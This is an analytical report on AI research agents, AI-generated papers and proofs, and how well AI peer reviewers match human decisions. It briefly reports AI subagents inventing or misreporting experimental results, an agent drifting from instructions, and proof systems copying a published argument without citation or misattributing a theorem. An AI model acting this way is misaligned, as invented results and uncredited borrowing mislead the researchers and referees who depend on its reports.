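Most AI-written text now reaches venues undisclosed. Nature's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* reports that Pangram Labs, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 19,490 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. It classified 1% as fully AI-generated and another 9% as more than half AI-generated. Such software estimates who wrote the text, not who did the research. It could miss an agent's paper that a person had rewritten, or flag a paper in which a language model wrote up a person's own experiments.

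Some careless use of AI gets through peer review. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified about 300 papers with invented references at ACL conferences. Half of them were at EMNLP 2025, which accepted more than 100 for its main programme or Findings, so acceptance does not guarantee that anyone looked up the references. An invented reference suggests that an author used a language model and did not check its output. It does not show that an AI system carried out the research, so these papers do not count as successes for research agents.

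Venues have responded with different rules. ICLR requires authors to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the output. It desk-rejects papers with extensive undisclosed use and treats invented references as a breach of its code of ethics. NeurIPS was stricter in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field and fall under a different policy from the main track. After checking Pangram's AI-detection software for false positives, the organisers decided to desk-reject 178 submissions (18.4%) as AI-generated. They requested evidence of substantial human engagement for another 123.

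A paper can be rejected because of how its author reviews other people's work. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers linked to those papers had broken its rules on using language models in reviews.

These rules make it harder to use real venues as a test. A developer who hides an agent's role may be breaking them, and one who declares it may lose blind review if the referees see the declaration. Sakana's arrangement avoids both problems, but it needs organisers willing to use their referees' time on the experiment. Rejections are also harder to interpret, since a venue may now turn a paper away because an AI wrote it rather than for any fault in the research.

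### Asking authors about their own papers

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) allows authors to use AI tools. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, authors are fully responsible for the result, and language models cannot be listed as authors. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, tested whether authors could meet that responsibility. Shah picked ten submissions that were heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. TMLR reports that most of these authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

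机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that one of the ten papers was withdrawn by its authors, another author declined to meet because of other commitments, and a third agreed to a meeting but did not turn up. For the other seven papers, Shah spoke to the authors, who ranged from undergraduates to university teachers. The questions covered the problem, the notation, the claimed results, technical expressions and the design of the experiments. For three papers, the authors could not answer even the basic questions. The journal rejected all ten.

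The sample was small and informal, and Shah chose only from papers that the journal already planned to reject, so the trial cannot show how common the problem is among TMLR's submissions or its published papers. A failed interview also doesn't prove that an AI system wrote the paper, since a person could have put their name to someone else's work. But the interviews did test whether anyone who signed the paper understands it, which reviewers cannot test from the manuscript alone.

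From January 2027, TMLR will require some authors to take an automated interview before their paper can go to full review, according to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). A paper written by an agent could then fail because its human author cannot explain it, however good the research is.

The journal will also expect much more ambitious projects than it did one or two years ago, because AI lets people do more with the same effort. If other venues do the same, a research agent will have to improve just to keep the same acceptance rate, and an acceptance in 2027 will require meeting a higher standard than one in 2025.

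## What do experts conclude when they grade AI research in a test built for the purpose?

Announcements of AI results in mathematics, like reports of accepted papers, often leave out failures and human help. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, extends a list of such gaps by the mathematician Terence Tao: developers often do not disclose costs, the answer may already have been in the literature, and nobody runs competing models on the same problems. Organisers of a purpose-built test can close most of these gaps by choosing the questions, running the systems themselves and publishing every result.

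Two such tests from mid-2026 had very different results. In a test by Kirgis and colleagues, experts firmly rejected both machine-learning papers that agents wrote. In First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, the best system wrote acceptable proofs for six of ten research-level problems.

### Design choices

A good question for such a test has an answer that people have found but not yet published. The graders then know that an answer exists, and the agent cannot look it up or remember it from training. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS. First Proof collected problems from mathematicians who already had complete proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that, to prevent leaks, contributors could try a problem only on AI models whose provider kept no data, and they promised not to work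 for AI companies between March and September 2026.

The choice of questions also sets the difficulty. First Proof tested each candidate problem on several models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and none solved any of the ten problems it kept. It dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a reference that nearly settled it. The remaining problems were probably harder for AI than a random sample of what mathematicians prove day to day. But each had a proof of at most eight pages, which makes them easier than many open problems.

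If the budget is too small, a failure may reflect the budget more than the AI's ability. Kirgis and colleagues asked the papers' authors how much computing the question needed. First Proof allowed 24 hours and set no limit on the amount of text a model could read or generate.

First Proof's referees didn't know which system wrote each proof, but they knew that every proof came from AI. Neither test mixed in human answers. An expert had checked each human proof in First Proof beforehand, but in a separate round where the author could make corrections. As a result, nobody knows how often the same graders would have rejected a competent person's attempt.

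| | Shadow evaluations | First Proof, second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Two, from unpublished papers | Ten, with unpublished proofs |
| Main limits | Six days and $3,000 of model use | 24 hours |
| Graders | The papers' own authors | Two or three specialists per proof |
| What graders knew | That an AI wrote the paper | That an AI wrote the proof, but not which one |
| Scale | NeurIPS review form, 1 to 6 overall | Four grades, from essentially flawless to reject |
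| Answers graded | 2 | 39 |

Both samples are small because grading them takes experts' time. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues defend small tests of this kind in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). They argue that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically, and so can overstate or understate what AI can do in practice. With only a few runs, researchers can also read the logs and find out why an agent failed.

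### Two machine-learning papers

One of the two questions in the shadow evaluations came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The team wanted to know whether someone could break a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

The other question concerned TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples in their input. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly, and that works without the correct answers for the new data.

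Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question through OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It could rent processors, search the web, delegate work to subagents and check its remaining time and money. The agents originally had five days. At the deadline, both handed in papers that their own AI reviewer still rated a weak reject, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day. The team also fixed a fault in OpenClaw and told the agents to make the papers more readable.

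David Africa, who co-wrote the original personas paper, gave the agent's version a 2 out of 6 (reject). Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original TabPFN paper, gave the agent's version a 1 (strong reject). Nguyen's main objection was that the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no internal signal could work, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's outputs, which Nguyen judged to be either an existing method or part of one. On artificially altered data, this alarm beat two established ones, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.60 on real changes in data.

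Africa found the choice of traits arbitrary. The agent had picked five, including "cheerful" and "verbose", and its results did not hold up when it extended the list to ten. Its main measure could also have made its control of a trait look better than it was, because the agent trained a model on text typical of the trait and then counted how many words typical of that trait the model produced.

Both authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and by how well they ran large experiments. They also found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. Africa singled out one finding as potentially significant. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly much more widely, but the agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect.

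Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results to make the papers look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

They identified five recurring failures in the logs: poor judgement of what makes a publishable result, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, reluctance to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drifting from instructions. The personas agent, for example, planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never changed direction again, though it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and dropped ideas after small, weak experiments, so they ended up with their least interesting ones. Each spent less than half of its $3,000.

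### How the agents used criticism

Each agent could send its drafts to a subagent that saw only the paper and a NeurIPS review form, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. In fifteen rounds of review, the subagent never recommended acceptance. In its final reviews, it made many of the same criticisms as the human experts. It called the personality traits "hand-picked" and pointed out that the failure of six statistics did not mean that every other statistic would fail.

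The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when the papers needed better data or a new approach. This made the papers more honest but also duller and harder to read. Nguyen praised the agent's candour about limitations, while Africa complained that the hedging often hid what the agent had done.

The form of the reviews may have contributed, because they listed serious flaws next to trivial ones and the agents treated both as about equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's favourable verdicts on early drafts, though it was the most lenient of the outside tools.

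Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at recognising poor research than at producing good research. If so, developers could use an AI reviewer's verdicts to train better agents. But both papers in this test were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have rejected them too. The reviewing subagent was also too generous, mostly giving weak rejects to papers that the experts rejected outright.

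### How much two rejections can show

Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors to estimate the probability that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. Estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%, with a median of 30%. If each paper really had a 30% chance, both would fail 49% of the time, so two rejections are only weak evidence against that forecast. The scores of 1 and 2 are more informative than the rejections alone, because they are well below 4, the score for a borderline accept.

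Nine of eleven co-authors expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except the fault in OpenClaw. Seven also expected selective reporting, but the agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

The graders are a more serious weakness. They had their own answers to the questions, knew an AI had written the papers, and co-wrote the evaluation. Africa wrote in an aside that the agent "basically misses the point of our paper", a comment Africa would have left out of a real review. Nguyen's inside knowledge partly helped the agent, because Nguyen had also found that the signals the agent rejected do not work.

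Some faults do not depend on the graders' preferences. The TabPFN agent compared its method with its own imitation of a rival method, although the rival's code was public. The personas paper had no graphs in its main text, whereas the original had 15. A stronger test would give a human team the same question and budget, and have the authors grade both papers without knowing which one the AI wrote.

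The scaffold could also be to blame. A fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made one clear improvement by finding a dataset with real changes over time or between settings, rather than relying on artificial ones. But it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little for a proper experiment or for writing. Kirgis and colleagues again found weak experiments and no new contribution, though they report no review scores for this paper.

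The repeat makes OpenClaw a less likely explanation, but one run is not enough to tell what a carefully designed scaffold would achieve. The instructions may also have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team already doubted that runaway AI self-improvement was imminent, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the logs.

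They announced a larger follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The two rejections are therefore early evidence about models that newer ones have overtaken.

*Real Science Is Harder than Benchmarks* (Ahmed, Amale and colleagues, 2026), a concurrent study in the natural sciences, used different graders, who had no solution of their own to defend. According to Kirgis and colleagues, specialised research agents wrote full papers on questions from published studies, and experts who had not worked on those studies compared the results with the originals. Because the original papers were public, an agent could have found the answer or learned it in training. As the title indicates, Ahmed and colleagues conclude that success on benchmarks overstates how well agents handle real research.

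### First Proof's second batch

First Proof began in February 2026 with ten problems that anyone could try to solve with AI. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some of the proofs nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much help the AI had received from mathematicians. For the second batch, in May and June, they ran every system themselves and tested only publicly available models. Nature described it as the first test in which mathematicians formally graded AI answers to research-level problems that were absent from the training data.

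One of the four systems was GPT-5.5 Pro, given a single prompt for each problem. The other three were scaffolds from academic teams. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

About 30 specialists met at Harvard to grade the proofs, which were labeled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger instead of the systems' names. Editors combined the two or three reports on each proof into a single grade. "Minor revisions" meant that any mathematical error was so easy to fix that the referee would not need to see the correction. "Major revisions" meant that the strategy might work but needed substantial repair, and "reject" meant that the proof was not clearly salvageable. A correct, comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor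 revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

If the top two grades count as a pass, ProofCouncil passed six problems, UCLA's system and GPT-5.5 Pro passed five each, and Momus passed one. Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. The Momus team reported timeouts that corrupted parts of its run, and ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of OpenAI errors. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved that problem, which is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six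 or seven".

The scaffolds cost much more and solved few additional problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper by the system's developers, covers the nine problems for which the system produced a proof. The system solved six of them and cost about $350 for each of the nine, while GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four and cost about $12 for each. The two additional solutions therefore cost roughly $1,500 apiece. UCLA's system cost even more and got passing grades on no more problems than the model it was built on.

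The time people had needed to solve a problem poorly predicted whether the systems could solve it. GPT-5.5 Pro produced a flawless proof for $11 of a result in lattice theory that had taken two mathematicians four to five months, though that time included working out what to prove, which the AI did not have to do. All four systems failed on a problem in metric geometry that its author had solved in about two weeks of part-time work. ProofCouncil found a new approach to a problem about randomly evolving equations, whose human solution had taken four to five weeks, and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

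The failed proofs often treated easy steps in great detail and skipped the hardest one. For the metric geometry problem, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which does not contain it. UCLA's system proved a weaker result instead. In another proof, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, and this error invalidated the argument. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding it.

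Citations were poor even in correct proofs. Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in six of ProofCouncil's nine proofs and at least eight of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten. One problem was a variation on Richard Schwartz's result about the shortest possible paper Möbius band, and three systems solved it by adapting his published argument. ProofCouncil followed parts of that argument line by line, including its labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would probably have rejected a human submission for this immediately, yet all three proofs passed with minor revisions.

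Passing First Proof therefore depends on the mathematics, and a journal might not publish a passing proof as it stands. Referees agreed that one of the UCLA system's passing proofs, which was long and badly written, fell below publication standards.

### The third batch

In October 2026, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems, each with a known proof of at most 12 pages. Referees now graded correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that an incorrect proof could receive a negative score for correctness, while a blank or openly partial answer received zero. If a wrong proof loses as much as a correct one gains, a system scores best by submitting only proofs that are more likely right than wrong, which saves referees time they would spend on confident but wrong proofs.

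The scale ran from −1 to 1, and a proof passed if it averaged at least 0.5. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, passed on nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone passed on seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) puts the cost at $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra, well below the June figures. The results suggest rapid progress in four months, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches because the problems and the scoring changed.

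The other three systems did much worse. MerLean, a scaffold that also used GPT-6 Astra, received passing grades on four problems, three fewer than the model alone. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, received none. Siege, Anthropic's scaffold for Claude Opus 5.5, received three. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege declined to submit anything for five of the problems. Three of its five attempts therefore passed, but a count of passes gives it no credit for declining the others.

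First Proof reports that the leading systems cited earlier work substantially better than before, but that gaps remained and the writing was still generally weak. Referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs and seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on four problems, but its average exposition score was negative for about a third of its proofs. First Proof plans its next batch for January 2027.

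### Why proofs and papers give different results

Part of the gap between the two tests comes from the grading. First Proof's referees in June could not fail a correct proof for being unoriginal or badly written, while the shadow evaluation used a conference form that counts originality and writing quality. A journal would have rejected several of the proofs that passed First Proof, or asked for them to be rewritten. The models' age is a less likely explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5 Pro and still failed to answer the TabPFN question.

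The tasks also differ in how much they leave the AI to decide. In First Proof, a mathematician had already decided what was worth proving and usually had a good idea of what a complete answer looked like. An agent writing an empirical paper must choose the data, the measure and the comparison, and decide when the evidence is strong enough. Africa and Nguyen criticised these decisions most.

A specialist can also check a proof from the page, although this takes time and skill, whereas the evidence for an empirical claim lies partly in code and data that the referee may never see. The grader does need to read the whole argument, because a system can reach a correct statement by a faulty proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports another system's attempts at the third-batch problems, but a language model graded them only by comparing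 their results with the published answers.

Criticism is also easier to act on in mathematics. If a reviewer finds a false step, the author knows what to repair, and adding a caveat will not make the proof valid. Researchers can answer criticism of an empirical paper by repeatedly weakening its claims, as the agents did. A reviewer's complaint that a dataset is too small or artificial does not tell the agent how to design a better study.

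Mathematics is still hard for AI when no short proof is known. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other models solved none, even though AI systems had by then settled several well-known open problems elsewhere. Each solution had to be in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, which may explain some of the difficulty.

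Agents can also do well outside mathematics when the goal is clear. In an earlier experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, which Kirgis and colleagues cite for contrast, an agent using OpenClaw and the older Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app by itself. Performance may therefore depend mainly on whether a task has a definite end point or requires the agent to decide what would count as a good result.

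First Proof cannot test this idea, because it gives every system a finished problem. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can propose interesting conjectures or useful definitions. A closer mathematical equivalent of a shadow evaluation would be to give an agent the subject of an unpublished paper without its theorems, then ask the paper's authors whether the agent had found anything worth proving.

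## How do AI reviewers score a paper, and do their verdicts match human decisions?

An AI reviewer can grade thousands of papers, whereas specialists had time to grade only two papers in the shadow evaluations and 39 proofs in First Proof's second batch. For *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) ran 23,652 AI reviews of conference submissions at about six cents each. At that price, developers can use AI reviewers to track the progress of their research agents. Yamada and colleagues used one to argue that The AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer models. Their argument depends on whether the reviewer's verdicts are reliable, so they compared them with human decisions.

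### The Automated Reviewer, step by step

The Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. It extracts the text from a paper's PDF and does not use the figures. The model receives this text, an instruction to act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious machine-learning venue, and the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. It fills in a review form with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions. It also gives marks for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, a confidence rating and a preliminary verdict.

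The model reviews the paper five times with the same prompt, so the reviews differ only because of randomness in how it generates text. It then acts as area chair, with instructions to be critical and cautious, look for consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion. It uses the five reviews and the guidelines to write a meta-review with the final decision.

The Automated Reviewer does not search the literature, so it judges originality from what the model learned in training. Yamada and colleagues gave it only the manuscript, without the code or data, to match how human referees usually work.

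Five reviews from one model are less useful than five from different people, because they share the model's biases. In trials of different set-ups, balanced accuracy was 0.72 with one review, 0.66 with three and 0.77 with five. The margins of error were around 0.1, so it is unclear how much the repetition helped.

### The comparison with human committees

Yamada and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on two sets of ICLR papers, whose decisions are public. The first set contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and o4-mini could have seen these papers and their reviews in training. The second contained papers from 2025, after the model's training cutoff. The human baseline comes from scoring one 2021 NeurIPS committee's decisions against a second committee's decisions on the same papers.

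They report balanced accuracy, the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, which is the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would reject. Another measure, F1, combines precision (the share of the reviewer's acceptances that are correct) and recall (the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts). It equals twice the number of correct acceptances, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false acceptances and the false rejections, so correct rejections do not count towards it.

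| | NeurIPS 2021 committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy if it rejected every paper | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| False acceptance rate | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| False rejection rate | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The committee's false acceptance rate is 17% here, rather than the 15% given earlier, because Yamada and colleagues exclude withdrawn papers. They conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as human reviewers. Its balanced accuracy fell only slightly on papers from after the cutoff, so memorized decisions probably contributed little to that accuracy.

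### Same balanced accuracy, opposite errors

On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer and the human committee have the same balanced accuracy, but their error rates are reversed. The Automated Reviewer wrongly accepts 52% of rejected papers and wrongly rejects 17% of accepted ones, while the committee's rates are 17% and 52%.

Suppose a conference receives 100 papers, of which 32 merit acceptance. The AI accepts about 62 papers, including about 27 of the 32 good ones, and 57% of its acceptances are errors. The committee accepts about 27 papers, including about 15 of the good ones, and 43% of its acceptances are errors.

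An acceptance from the AI therefore raises the probability that a paper merits acceptance from 32% to only 43%, while one from the committee raises it to 57%. The AI's rejections are more informative, since only about 14% of the papers it rejects merit acceptance, compared with 23% for the committee. The AI is therefore more useful for screening out weak papers than for showing that a paper is good, which is usually what developers of research agents want to do.

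The AI reviewer's leniency is easy to change with an added instruction. In the trials, the single-review version had a false acceptance rate of 45% and a false rejection rate of 15%. When Yamada and colleagues told it to reject if uncertain, the false acceptance rate fell to 18% and the false rejection rate rose to 41%, close to the human pattern, while balanced accuracy barely changed (0.72 to 0.73). When they told it to accept if uncertain, the rates were 88% and 0%. The final version used neither instruction.

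They also ran the Automated Reviewer on the three papers they had sent to the ICLR workshop. With its usual instructions, it judged all three too weak for a conference. After they adjusted the prompt to a workshop's standard, it passed only the paper that the workshop's referees also favoured. This is encouraging but weak evidence that it agrees with human referees, because picking one of the three papers at random would have given the same result a third of the time.

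### Why the F1 scores are not comparable

Yamada and colleagues report that the Automated Reviewer's F1 is significantly higher than the human committee's. But F1 depends heavily on the share of papers in the sample that the venue accepted, *p*. A reviewer that accepts every paper has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). ICLR accepted 44% of the papers in the 2025 sample, so a reviewer that accepted everything would score 0.61 there, well above the committee's 0.49. In the NeurIPS sample, where *p* is 27%, it would score 0.42.

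If the Automated Reviewer kept its 2025 error rates on a sample with the NeurIPS acceptance rate, its F1 would be about 0.51, and its lead over the committee would shrink from 0.18 to 0.02. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two sets of papers could explain the gap.

### From a score to a verdict

AI reviewers differ greatly in how generous they are. In October and November 2026, Leysen and colleagues had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 7% of them a weak accept or better, compared with 17% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 80% for Gemini 4 Argon, 96% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 99% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. An "accept" from Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore carried almost no information in this test. The language models were on a low-effort setting and mostly did no reasoning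 before giving a rating, so they might be more discerning with more time.

Earlier models show similar differences. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B rated ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points higher than human referees did, while GPT-5.4 rated them 0.54 points lower. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that two older models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, gave every group of manuscripts an average score between 7.0 and 7.2 when given only the text. Human referees gave average scores of 3.4 to the clear rejections and 6.8 to the clear acceptances.

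An AI reviewer that scores too generously can still rank papers sensibly. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) took all 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions that had human scores and had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rate each from 1 to 10 using only the title and abstract. They counted 6 or more as an acceptance. The model rejected just 0.5% of the papers that human referees had scored below 6. When Huang and Zhou raised the model's threshold until it rejected the same share of papers as the humans, 59.5%, its agreement with them rose from a kappa of 0.004 to 0.112, although the order of the papers had not changed.

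They also tried a tournament, in which the model compared papers in pairs and a chess-style rating system turned the results into scores. This removed much of the leniency but did not rank the papers any better, and it took about four times as many requests to the model. Even with the adjusted threshold, the agreement was poor. Agreement between one human referee and the average of the others had a kappa of 0.341. Rejecting every paper would have been more accurate than any of the AI methods. Newer models that read the whole paper should do better.

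Setting a threshold this way requires a large set of papers with a known acceptance rate. A single AI-written paper can't be ranked by itself, so its score means little unless the same reviewer also scores human-written papers for comparison.

### How well newer reviewers rank papers

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold score for acceptance. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

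Three studies report how well AI reviews match human decisions on ICLR 2026 papers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) compared AIPR, a reviewing tool Georgantas built, with a one-paragraph prompt to the same model. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used the conference's real reviews. Detection software had classified 21% of these as fully AI-generated. For the 8,015 papers with at least one AI-generated and one human-written review, the study compared how well each kind of review's scores predicted the decision.

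| Source of the scores | Study | Papers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated reviews at the conference | Baumann and colleagues | 8,015 | 0.71 |
| Other reviews at the conference | Baumann and colleagues | 8,015 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *Style over Substance?* | 504 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4, one-paragraph prompt | Georgantas | 100 | 0.80 |
| AIPR with GPT-5.4-mini | Georgantas | 300 | 0.82 |
| AIPR with GPT-5.4 | Georgantas | 100 | 0.87 |

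These figures do not show that AIPR ranks papers better than human referees. Georgantas's main sample made the task easier, because a third of its accepted papers were orals (papers that a conference selects for a talk), compared with about 4% of accepted papers at ICLR 2026.

The comparison by Baumann and colleagues also has problems. Area chairs saw both kinds of review before deciding, but papers probably had more human reviews than AI-generated ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise. A referee who had an AI write the review text may still have chosen the score personally.

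AIPR reviews a paper in two passes. In the first, the model reads the paper and marks it on novelty, applicability, rigour, clarity and citations, following about 2,200 words of instructions. In the second, it checks its comments against the paper and searches a database for missing references. A fixed formula turns the marks into an overall score in which novelty and applicability each count twice as much as rigour. With the one-paragraph prompt, the model only rates how good the paper is on a scale from 0 to 100.

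AIPR's lead of 0.07 over the simple prompt could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.16. Most of AIPR's ability to rank papers seems to come from the underlying model. However, its extra steps made the scores more consistent, with repeated scores of the same paper having a standard deviation of 0.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the simple prompt.

AIPR was also good at identifying weak papers. Conference referees and chairs had rejected 90% of the papers in its lowest-scoring fifth, compared with half of the main sample overall and 18% of the highest-scoring fifth.

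AI reviewers have more trouble telling the best accepted papers from the rest. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 papers, a third of them orals, a third posters (the ordinary form of acceptance) and a third rejections. All three models gave higher scores to accepted papers than to rejected ones, but none distinguished orals from posters. Human reviewers' scores did differ between orals and posters, partly because the conference used those scores to choose the orals. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two human committees barely agreed on which papers deserved a talk either.

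Closeness to human scores can make an AI reviewer look better than it is. *Style over Substance?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer to the average human score than a separate human referee's were (0.882 versus 0.835, where 1 is a perfect match). But a reviewer can do well on this measure by giving every paper a middling score, because that score is never far from the average.

Correlations with human scores also depend on the sample. The method tested by Huang and Zhou had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.42 in a sample chosen to cover the quality range evenly, but 0.20 across all submissions. Most submissions are of middling quality and hard to tell apart, so a correlation from a sample with many very good and very bad papers overstates how well an AI reviewer would do on an ordinary batch.

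### Searching, training and panels

Some AI reviewers follow a longer procedure. The reviewer in *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) first identifies a paper's contributions and methods, then searches an index of about a million papers for direct competitors and other approaches to the same problem. It then judges novelty, experiments and likely impact. Finally, it checks that the paper or the search results support its own factual statements.

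Vats and colleagues tested this reviewer on 650 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2026. It agreed with the conference's decision on 76.2% of papers when it ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 67.2% on MiniMax M2.7. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which has a similar design, agreed on 71.1%, though according to *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) its written verdicts are favourable for 52% of rejected papers. Agreement varied more between the two models than between the two systems. These agreement rates are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the papers the conference rejected.

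Other developers train a model on past reviews. Vats and colleagues give two examples. OpenReviewer was trained directly on expert reviews, and Remor was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human preferences. Training can teach a model how a particular venue uses its rating scale, but it can also teach it the referees' habits and mistakes. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) sorted the comments on 3,900 papers into 23 categories and found that a single referee covered about five of them on average. For 22% of the papers, it identified at least one comment as wrong because another referee disagreed and the area chair's summary supported that referee.

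A third approach is to combine several different models in a panel. This helps if the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and a Claude model review 60 ICLR papers. The AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. If every model in a panel had these correlations, their combined scores would have a correlation of at most 0.15/√0.49, or about 0.21, with human scores, however many models were added. The 0.15 is imprecise because it comes from only 60 papers, but models that agree with each other can still disagree with human referees.

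### How far AI reviewers agree with each other

Agreement between AI reviewers varies widely. Leysen and colleagues tested six of them on papers by ordinary conference authors, and the rank correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Two other studies looked at papers written by research agents.

*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 15 research proposals from FARS, the system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, to four other research agents, including both versions of The AI Scientist. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the agents' 60 papers and FARS's own 15 on a scale of 1 to 5. The FARS papers averaged between 2.14 and 2.47, depending on the reviewer, and the other agents' papers averaged between 1.00 and 1.87.

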